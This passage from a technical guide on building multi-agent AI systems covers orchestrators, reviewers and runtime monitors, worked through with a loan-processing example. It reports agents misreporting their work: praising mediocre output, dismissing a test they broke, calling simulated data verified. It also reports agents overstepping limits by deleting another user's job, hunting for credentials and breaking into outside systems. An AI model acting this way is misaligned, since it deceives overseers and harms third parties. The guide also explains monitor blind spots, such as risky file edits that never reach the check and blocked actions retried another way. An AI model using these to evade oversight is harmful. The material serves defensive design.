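Readers often cite the study for the claim that independent agents multiply errors by 17.2 and that an orchestrator limits the multiplication to 4.4. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research site, Kim and Liu (2026) encouraged this reading by describing the figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Banu likewise treats them as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's.

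The revised study calls 17.2 and 4.4 trace-level factors and estimates them from the tokens in the agents' traces. Kim and colleagues use them to show how coordination failures compound as agents interact, not how often the final answer is wrong. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, so a team that failed 17.2 times as often would fail on more than 900% of them, which is impossible. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, and centrally coordinated teams failed about 1.0 times as often.

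Error amplification was also not a significant predictor of success by itself (p = 0.658). It was significant in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), but the regression gives little evidence about why. Each architecture has one amplification figure, applied to every benchmark, so the effect of amplification can't be separated from the effects of other differences between architectures. A builder should not expect an orchestrator to cut failures to a quarter just because an amplification figure of 4.4 is about a quarter of 17.2, though these results don't show that checking is useless.

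### What a handoff costs

PlanCraft illustrates a general problem with splitting sequential work. When one agent takes over from another, it usually receives a summary, which cannot contain more information about the work than the full record did. Banu gives the example of fixing a software bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. One agent needs 300 tokens. Three agents need 390, because each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the receiver to work out what the message left out. The split is worthwhile only if one of the agents has access or abilities that the others lack.

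Experiments on questions that require facts from several documents support this. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five team designs, using three model families and equal numbers of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless it had become worse at using its context.

A well-chosen division of work can still make a large difference. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a comparison in which sampling one model several times and combining the answers beat six automated multi-agent frameworks on almost every task, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on a task with a lot of context, where the automated frameworks also failed, a division of work designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

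### Cursor's integrator and its replacements

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried adding and removing supervisors in a much larger system. In an experiment that Fortune (2026) reported in January, hundreds of its agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three while waiting for access to it. A better way of sharing the file fixed the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project.

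Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator to handle quality control and resolve conflicts between the workers' changes. It removed this role because the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved and workers could already handle conflicts themselves. The remaining agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

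An integrator probably becomes a bottleneck because workers finish tasks faster than it can review them. If a lender's workers finish 120 files an hour and one reviewer needs a minute for each, 60 files will be waiting after one hour and 480 after eight. The judge avoided this problem because it made one decision per cycle, no matter how many changes the workers had made.

Cursor's later experience complicates the lesson. The company conceded in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser fell far short of polished software. It also reversed its view that workers handled conflicts well, because it found that they tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. In the new system, described in July, a neutral agent steps in when two changes conflict, a second agent reconciles design documents when planners contradict each other, and several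 reviewers look at the work from different angles. Cursor therefore restored much of the integrator's job but divided it among agents with narrower tasks.

To compare the two systems, Cursor had both rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code. It scored the results on millions of database queries hidden from the agents. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the queries, depending on the models used, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system ran for less than two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours.

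Lin suspects that the reviewers improved the quality of the runs a great deal. But Cursor changed the planners' prompts, the version-control software and the handling of oversized files at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the reviewers or the neutral agent. Some of it came from ordinary software. When an agent changes a core part of the code, the compiler rejects everything that still depends on the old design, so the other agents can see exactly what to update.

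### When the orchestrator is the weak point

The formula at the start of this section assumes that the hub only removes errors. An orchestrator also plans and assigns the work, and doing either badly can ruin the job. If this happens with probability q, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p(1 − d))^n. In the lender's example, a q of 10% raises the failure rate from 12% to 21%. If q exceeds about 32%, the lender would have fewer failures without a hub, assuming that ordinary software could assign the subtasks without errors.

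Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failures in four systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, all with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. Annotators attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator's planning or routing and the rest to the workers' use of tools. The orchestrators often lost track of the task's state, then repeated steps or stopped too early. In the retrieval system, annotators attributed 79.0% of the failures to the orchestrator.

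These percentages describe who was responsible for failed jobs, so they are not values of q. They also somewhat overstate the orchestrator's share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. When a worker makes a mistake, a capable orchestrator often tries to recover by changing the plan. If that doesn't work, the failure can look like bad planning even though it began with the worker.

A second experiment by the same group tested a range of models as orchestrators of seven workers on 679 tasks. GPT-5 scored 92.65 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from workers' errors but completed only 11.71% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most, at 44.14%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably complete more. But GPT-5's two scores suggest that an orchestrator shouldn't be judged only by how well it catches other agents' mistakes.

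More reasoning did not help either. When GPT-5 was set to think less, token use fell by about 69% and the share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports in the orchestrator's context.

The evidence is less clear on whether a builder should spend more on the orchestrator or on the workers. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same family on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did two to five percentage points better each time than the reverse. Cursor took the opposite approach in its cheapest SQLite run. A strong model, Opus 4.8, did the planning and accounted for about two-thirds of the $1,339 bill, while a cheaper model did the rest of the work. The result eventually passed the whole test suite. Cheap workers may be enough when the planner can specify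 each worker's task in detail, which is easier with a database manual than with an open-ended search.

### Choosing between a single agent, an external check and a supervisor

A builder should start with a single agent and measure how often it succeeds on a sample of real jobs. A single agent is usually the right choice when each step depends on the one before, the material fits comfortably in one context window and no other agent would have better information or tools. A success rate above roughly half is another reason to doubt that a team would do better. If the results aren't good enough, the builder should next add a check on the agent's work.

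That check should be external wherever code can settle the question. A program can recalculate a debt-to-income ratio, confirm that a credit report is recent and reject a loan above the limit, and its result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Suppose code can catch every error in six of the lender's ten subtasks, and the workers then correct them. The failure rate falls from 40% to about 19% without a supervisory agent. If the lender can tolerate the remaining errors or leave them to staff, it doesn't need to add one.

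A supervisory agent is worth adding when the remaining errors require judgement or comparing several workers' results. In lending, examples include misreading a payslip with an unusual layout, or writing a draft that has every figure correct but is unfair to the applicant. A supervisor that catches 75% of the errors in the other four subtasks would bring the failure rate down to about 5%, less than half the rate when it checks all ten by itself. It needs access to the evidence and enough capacity to keep up with the workers. The case for adding one is stronger when the parts of the job are independent, as they were in Finance Agent, because the team also gains from working in parallel.

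The supervisor must also save more money than it costs. If each failed file costs the lender $200 to fix, lowering the failure rate from 19% to 5% saves about $27 a file, so the supervisor's fees, delays and false alarms must cost less than that in total. Before committing to a supervisor, the lender should run the same files through the same workers with and without it. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Cursor made this comparison.

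## Checking finished work before it is accepted

Agents usually check their own work before handing it in, but passing such a check is weak evidence that the work is correct. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, applied the benchmark's official tests, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents checked 99.5% of their solutions. They detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those, so self-checking fixed roughly 30% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, so a worker's report that its own work is faulty is worth acting on.

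One problem is that agents judge work too leniently. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst for subjective work such as page design. Using a separate agent as the reviewer can help, but that agent is also a language model and tends to be generous towards other models' output. Still, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own work.

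A separate reviewer also needs a procedure:

1. Write the acceptance criteria before the work starts.
2. Give the reviewer the original request, the product and the source documents as well as the worker's summary.
3. Run external checks.
4. Ask the reviewer for a verdict with evidence.
5. Return specific faults to the worker.
6. Stop after a fixed number of rounds and pass the work to a person.

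Suppose a loan applicant earns $48,000 a year, or $4,000 a month, and would owe $1,800 a month on all debts including the new loan. The lender caps the debt-to-income ratio at 40%. The payslip agent records the annual $48,000 as monthly income, so the ratio comes out at 3.75% instead of 45%, and the drafting agent recommends approval.

### Criteria before the work starts

Before any agent opens the file, the lender writes down the requirements for accepting it. The recorded monthly income must match one month's gross pay on the payslip. Every figure must name the document and line it came from. The ratio must be correct and no higher than 40%, and the letter must give the real reasons for the decision.

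Without these criteria, the reviewer has to infer the standard from the draft, which contains no hint that pay periods matter. The reviewer will probably check that the argument is clear and the sums add up, and this file would pass both checks.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full traces of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and judge which controls could have caught each error. Claude judged that fixing the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start could have caught the error in 67% of the runs, and that an independent reviewer that read the evidence the worker had ignored could have caught it in 74%. Nobody has tested these judgements by rerunning the systems with the controls in place.

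### The request and the source documents

The worker's summary of the loan file might read: "Income confirmed from payslip. Debt-to-income ratio 3.75%, well within the limit. Recommend approval." A reviewer that sees only this summary has no reason to object, so it approves the loan. If it also has the payslip, it can see that the annual salary is $48,000 and the month's gross pay is $4,000, and it rejects the file.

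A reviewer needs the original request because an error can enter before the worker starts. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, and the team answered the wrong question. A reviewer that saw only the manager's version would have found nothing wrong. If an applicant asks to repay a loan over ten years and the orchestrator tells the workers five, the reviewer needs the application form to notice the mistake.

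Even with the documents, though, agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and the agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

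### External checks first

Ordinary code should check the file before the reviewer does. Running the code costs almost nothing, and the reviewer can then concentrate on questions that need judgement. A lender that skips this step pays for a model to do arithmetic, which the model sometimes gets wrong.

Passing a test rules out only the errors that the test checks for, however. Recalculating the ratio in this file gives 1,800 ÷ 48,000 = 3.75%, which matches the draft, because the error is in the income figure. A better test would multiply the recorded monthly income by 12 and compare the result, $576,000, with the yearly income on the application form. Lenders won't think of every such test in advance, so whenever a reviewer finds a fault that code could have found, someone should write a test for it.

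One useful test is whether any agent produced the work. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

The result of an external check should go to the orchestrator as well as the worker, because the worker may dismiss a failure and the orchestrator can block the work. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue's account of its own tests, describes an agent that broke an existing test while correcting code, saw the test fail, logged the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code anyway.

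### A verdict with evidence

For each criterion, the reviewer should return "pass", "fail" or "cannot determine", with the value it found and where it found it. For the loan file, the entry on income would read: "Fail. The file records $48,000 a month. The payslip gives $48,000 as annual salary and $4,000 as gross pay for March."

If the reviewer returns only "approved", nobody can tell whether it opened the payslip. If it also has to quote a line from the payslip, a program can check that the line is there. The quotation doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the document, but requiring one makes it harder to approve the work without opening the payslip. It also helps with the unused evidence in Wang and colleagues' traces, because a reviewer that has to copy out the month's gross pay is less likely to overlook it.

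Each criterion also needs its own threshold. If the lender averages the results into one score, a file that passes nine checks but lists the wrong income still looks good.

### Specific faults and a limit on rework

The reviewer then needs to tell the worker what to fix. If it only says "rejected", the worker might rewrite the letter and keep the wrong income. It could instead say, "The income field holds the annual salary, not one month's pay. Extract the income again and redo everything that depends on it." This message leaves out the correct figure so that the worker has to go back to the payslip and the reviewer has a newly extracted figure to compare on the second pass.

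Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 failed runs, and in 34 an agent retried, made a new plan or responded in some other way. No response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Agents can also ignore advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, found that ignored advice became a substantial source of failure on software tasks when the agents did not decide for themselves when to consult.

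Corrections can also damage sound work. In Imbue's pipeline, one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third made the corrections. On 15 tasks where the first agent's code already passed every test, the reviewer raised issues in eight, mostly requests for more tests, and the corrections broke the code in one of them.

Long comments made such damage more likely when a weaker model did the correcting. On one task, the weaker model changed four lines after reading a short summary of three faults, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full review of the same faults, it rewrote 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only eight tests. Over 64 trials, the weaker model changed an average of 46 lines after full comments and 19 after summaries, while a stronger model changed 11 and 9. Letting the weaker model skip any correction it was unsure of eliminated the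 worst failures. The lender should therefore keep the reviewer's full evidence in the record, send the worker a short statement of each fault, and allow the worker to reply that it cannot fix one.

In the loan file, the payslip agent now records $4,000. The ratio becomes 45%, which is over the limit, so the drafting agent has to replace its approval with a refusal or a referral to staff. The programs and the reviewer must check the whole file again, because almost everything in it has changed.

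Two or three rounds of revision are a reasonable limit. Every extra attempt is another chance for the reviewer to accept wrong work, as the hard-to-read payslips showed earlier. Later versions also aren't always better. When Anthropic's engineer had agents redesign a web page 5 to 15 times in response to criticism, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so it makes sense to keep every version.

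### Letting the planner write the criteria

People can write criteria for loan files in advance because the files are all alike, but they can't do this when an orchestrator splits each job differently. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) therefore have the planner write the criteria. Their system, VeriMAP, divides a job into subtasks, names every input and output, and attaches tests to each subtask. Each test is a short Python program if code can express the requirement, and otherwise an instruction to a verifier agent. If any test fails, the subtask fails, and the worker receives the error message or explanation and tries again, with three attempts by default. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the job restarts, for up to five rounds by default.

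Xu and colleagues compared this with a generic verifier that judged each result against the subtask's instructions. Both setups used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the workers. The planner's tests raised accuracy from 29.0% to 41.2% on olympiad mathematics and from 28.4% to 40.5% on a set of hard programming tasks. Much of the gain came from more effective replanning after a failure, which added about nine percentage points on each set with the planner's tests, compared with about five on the mathematics and none on the programming with the generic verifier.

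The method did worse on questions that require searching several articles. It scored about the same as the generic verifier with GPT-4.1 as planner, but ten points lower with o3 and 14 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning such a task well may be harder than answering the question directly. The type of test may also contribute. Programming tasks averaged 14 code tests and two or three in natural language, while the search questions averaged seven in natural language and almost none in code. If each of seven tests wrongly fails good work 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 30% of good answers will fail at least one. Rejecting work for a single failure is safe with code tests but risky with many natural-language tests.

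A single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools scored 40.8% on the olympiad problems, almost the same as the VeriMAP team. The planner's tests enabled a team of cheap workers to match the planner's model working alone, which is useful mainly if using those workers saves money.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that builds complete web applications from prompts of one to four sentences and follows most of the procedure above. It uses three agents, a planner that expands the prompt into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that tests it. The planner describes what the product should do and avoids technical detail, because a technical mistake in the specification would affect everything built from it. The generator and evaluator are separate because the engineer had seen agents judge their own work leniently.

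In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before each stage, it proposed what it would build and how the evaluator could check it, and the two agents exchanged files until they agreed. In one project, a tool for making video games, the agreement for a single stage had 27 criteria.

Besides reading the code, the evaluator controlled a web browser and clicked through the running application as a user would, because applications from earlier versions of the system often looked impressive but broke when someone used them. It also tested the database and the interfaces between programs. It graded product depth, function, visual design and code quality, and the stage failed if any grade fell below its threshold.

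The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. It also tried the obvious features and missed subtler bugs in unusual cases. The engineer read its logs for verdicts to disagree with and rewrote the prompt to correct them. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in features deep in the application. A lender can tune a reviewer the same way, by having an underwriter mark the verdicts they would have changed.

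For the game-making tool, the full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, although a wall in one level was too high to jump over. The evaluator's share of the improvement is unknown, because this case study compares one run with another, the person who built the system also judged the results, and the planner had expanded the prompt into 16 features.

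When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer tried to simplify the system. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer removed one at a time. Dividing the work into stages turned out to be unnecessary with the new model, and the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The engineer kept the planner because the generator attempted less without it.

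The evaluator was still useful on harder jobs. During a four-hour, $124 build of a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button changed state without recording anything. On tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, the evaluator only added cost. Models have improved a good deal since Opus 4.6, so they can probably handle more tasks without an evaluator now. A builder who changes the worker's model should measure again whether the evaluator is worth its cost.

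### How often verification fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to classify these failures from traces. The study covered seven multi-agent frameworks and more than 200 tasks, used six expert annotators, and produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
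| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
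| Task verification | 23.5% | Ending too early (6.2%), no verification or an incomplete one (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

Better reviewing might prevent more than 23.5% of failures, because that figure excludes some mistakes a reviewer could have noticed. If a worker disobeys the specification, for example, the mistake counts under system design even if a reviewer could have noticed it. Labelling a run as incorrect verification also doesn't show what the reviewer should have checked. In the 44 runs to which Wang and colleagues applied this label, the original error was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in another 16, and a corrupted handoff in six.

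Cemri and colleagues also tried changing the verification step, with mixed results. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, went from solving 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) to solving 13 (40.6%). They attribute the gain to an added verification step in the paper's text, but to a new arrangement of the agents in one of its tables. Chance could also explain a difference of five tasks. In AG2, another framework, adding a verifier brought no significant gain with GPT-4.

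A later study, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), presents its shares for the 14 MAST failure modes as coming from its own traces of agents diagnosing computer outages. All 14 match the original MAST figures to the decimal. Two different sets of traces would not produce that match, so the shares almost certainly come from the original study and don't confirm it.

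Jha and colleagues' comparison of failed and successful runs is more informative. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. They call verification failures strongly predictive of task failure. Some of that link follows by definition, since an agent that checks and accepts a wrong diagnosis has verified incorrectly.

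Wang and colleagues report 44 runs labelled with missing or incomplete verification, 44 with incorrect verification and 22 with ending too early. A run could have several labels, so the fair comparison is with all the labels they report. Verification accounts for 110 of those 274 labels, or 40%, against 23.5% in the original study. The higher share is not evidence that reviewing has got worse, because the runs came mostly from two systems, all of them had failed, and a model did the labelling.

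MAST also leaves out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen failures developers had reported on GitHub, and judged that 39 did not fit any of MAST's modes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the taxonomy is based on agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. A lender whose agents deal with a credit bureau's agents will encounter failures that depend on each side having private information, some of which fit no MAST category. MAST is a helpful checklist for reading traces, but its percentages are a poor guide to how any particular system will fail.

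### What AI code reviewers find and miss

Code review offers the best evidence on how well AI reviewers perform, because developers later discover many of the bugs that a reviewer should have caught. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull request, or proposed code change, that had introduced it. It then gave the pull requests to nine AI reviewers, the best of which found about a third of the bugs.

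Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would overestimate how well it catches bugs, because a comment about style or unusual inputs can be useful even when the reviewer misses the bug that matters.

Every model found more bugs when it criticised and revised its own review before submitting it. The two strongest models then found 46% and 49% of high-severity bugs, compared with 27% and 26% of medium-severity ones. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so current reviewers probably find more. However, Pereira and colleagues had excluded bugs that a model had classified as impossible to detect from the code change.

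The measured accuracy of review comments depends on who judges them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The reviewer uses several agents to look for bugs and verifies each one before reporting it, which should reduce false alarms. But engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true share of wrong findings could be higher.

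*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports much lower figures. It compared AI comments with 1,505 reference comments on the same code. With two of the models tested, 7–8% of the comments from Anthropic's Claude Code matched a reference comment, and its comments covered 23–29% of the references. With the newer Claude Opus 4.8, 16% of its comments matched, and they covered 13% of the references. OpenAI's Codex made fewer comments, of which 28% matched, but they covered only 5% of the references. The study was testing its own competing tool, which performed better overall.

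A comment that matches no reference can still be correct. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviewers do. It judges a review by whether it leads to corrected code that passes tests based on the human reviewers' concerns, rather than by comparing wording. The share of sound comments is therefore probably between the match rates and Anthropic's 99%, a range too wide to help much in choosing a reviewer.

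Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. People still decide whether to approve changes. Pereira and colleagues likewise advise using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide which changes go in. For a lender, that means an AI reviewer's rejection can hold a loan file, but its approval shouldn't release one until the lender knows how many bad files the reviewer lets through.

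## Watching agents while they work and stepping in

A review of the finished loan file comes too late if an agent has already sent the money to the wrong account. Most mistakes can wait for the reviewer, because a draft that nobody outside the company has seen is easy to correct. Payments, deletions and messages are much harder to take back. The bank may not be able to recall a transfer, a deleted document may have no copy, and an applicant who has read an approval letter will expect the loan. For these actions the lender needs a monitor, which watches the work in progress or reads its record soon afterwards.

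Agents do take such actions unasked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials. Both were trying to finish the user's task, so a monitor that checks only for bad intentions would probably miss cases like these.

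### Which agents and actions to cover

Checking every tool call is slow. Suppose agents make 200 calls on a loan file and each check takes three seconds. Checking them all adds ten minutes, while checking only the ten that pay, send, delete or change something outside the file adds 30 seconds.

Anthropic divides actions similarly in auto mode, a setting where a monitor model, instead of the user, approves the coding agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because version control keeps the old versions. The monitor checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes outside the project and the creation of helper agents, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them.

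The weakness of this division is that an edit to a file can have effects elsewhere. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode had a miss rate of 81% in a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios from running computer systems. Many of the risky changes never reached the monitor because the agent made them by editing project files. Ambiguous cases are harder than ordinary work, so 81% is a poor estimate of misses in daily use, but the gap in coverage would exist in easy cases too. A lender could have the same gap if any worker can edit the loan file and ordinary software pays whatever account is listed there. A worker could then misdirect the money without ever calling the payment tool. The lender should therefore check a change to the account field as strictly as the payment itself.

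Users also create gaps in oversight. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

A monitor catches a share c(1 − m) of harmful actions, where c is the share it covers and m is the share of those that it misses. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% catches 90% of harmful actions under full coverage, but only 45% if half of them happen where it isn't running. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current monitor was not running at the time. In its report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry,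 2026), OpenAI estimates that this monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

Monitors also need to check handoffs between agents. When an agent in auto mode gives a task to a helper, the monitor checks the instruction before the helper starts. Otherwise the helper's own monitor would treat the instruction as the user's request, and everything in it would look authorised. When the helper finishes, the monitor reads its full action history and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong. A monitor on the lender's payment agent likewise needs to see the signed application, because an orchestrator's instruction to pay doesn't prove that the applicant agreed to the details.

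### What the monitor sees

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or the internal activity of its model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared the first two for detecting misbehaviour. Monitors given only tool calls and final answers had middling results. Those given only the written reasoning did significantly better, and those given everything did best.

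In Anthropic's auto mode, a monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers found that the monitor got worse at catching unauthorised actions when they also showed it the agent's own messages and the tool results. They think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's account of itself less influence on the verdict. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

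These results are compatible because the monitors were checking for different things. Written reasoning can reveal what an agent is trying to do. But whether the user authorised an action depends on what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do, and the agent's explanation can only make this harder to judge.

But if the agent tries to cancel a job using a number that the user never mentioned, a monitor that can't see the tool results can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A lender's monitor would have the same problem with account numbers. Ordinary code could solve it by attaching the source of each account number to the payment request.

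A monitor can miss considerably fewer attacks when it knows more about the agent's surroundings. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private, since an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

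Written reasoning helps a monitor only if the model writes down the part that matters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

This is a reason to monitor a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of putting these numbers into words. One model writes a description of the numbers, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases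 in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, though its text never mentioned this. But the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so a fluent description can still mislead.

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that use tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A lender that rents its model from a provider usually can't read internal activity at all, so it has to rely on the model's actions and whatever reasoning the provider shows.

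### Before the action or afterwards

Checking an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the result. A monitor that reads the trace afterwards can only limit the damage, but it doesn't delay the agent, so it can use a slower model and consider a whole series of actions together.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it then made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

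A lender can sometimes delay an action without delaying the agent. If all payments leave in one batch at four o'clock, a monitor has time to read the full trace of each file while the agents move on to other work. Deleted files can go to a holding folder that ordinary code empties after 30 days. The applicant may wait a few hours longer for the money, and the lender pays for some extra storage.

Reading traces afterwards still helps catch problems that no single action reveals. A payment agent that changes one applicant's account details may be correcting a typing error, but if it does this in 30 files in a week, something is probably wrong with the agent or the form. For urgent problems, the lender should measure how long after an action a person reads the alert. If the bank can recall a transfer for two hours, someone who reads the alert after three hours is too late to recall it.

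### What the monitor may do

A monitor's powers range from making a note to stopping the work, and each has its own cost when the alarm is false.

| Power | What happens | Cost of a false alarm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records its concern and the agent continues | A reader's time | Prevents nothing by itself |
| Ask | A person confirms or rejects the action | A question and a wait | People who get many requests stop reading them closely |
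| Pause | The file or the agent stops until someone releases it | Everything that depends on it waits | Someone has to be available |
| Block | The monitor refuses one action and gives a reason | Usually one more attempt | The agent may try the same thing another way |
| Undo | The system returns to an earlier state | Agents repeat sound work | Cannot recover a letter or guarantee the return of money |
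| Escalate | A stronger model or a person takes over the case | More computation or staff time | Limited by staff capacity |

Blocking a single action disrupts work less than stopping the agent. In auto mode, the agent is told why the action was blocked and instructed to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending a long session.

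Retries need a limit, as they did with the hard-to-read payslips. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent tries three harmful versions, each with an independent chance of being missed, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Auto mode therefore asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the program ends if there is no user to ask. A lender that runs agents overnight needs a similar rule, such as leaving the payment on hold until morning.

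Some actions shouldn't depend on a monitor's judgement of each case. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user requests it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A lender could apply the same rule to applicants' identity documents.

For other actions, the right response depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose holding a payment costs $10 in staff time and a misdirected payment loses $20,000. If a hold always prevents the loss, it saves money on average when the chance of an error is above one in 2,000. Staff would have to review a great many payments at that threshold, so the lender needs cheaper checks to screen payments first.

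### One loan payment through three checks

Suppose the lender has approved a $20,000 loan and a reviewer has accepted the file. The bank rejects the payment because the account number on the application is missing a digit. The payment agent searches the lender's records, finds an account under the same name from an application four years earlier, and prepares to use it. Ordinary code confirms that the amount matches the approval and that the account number has the right format.

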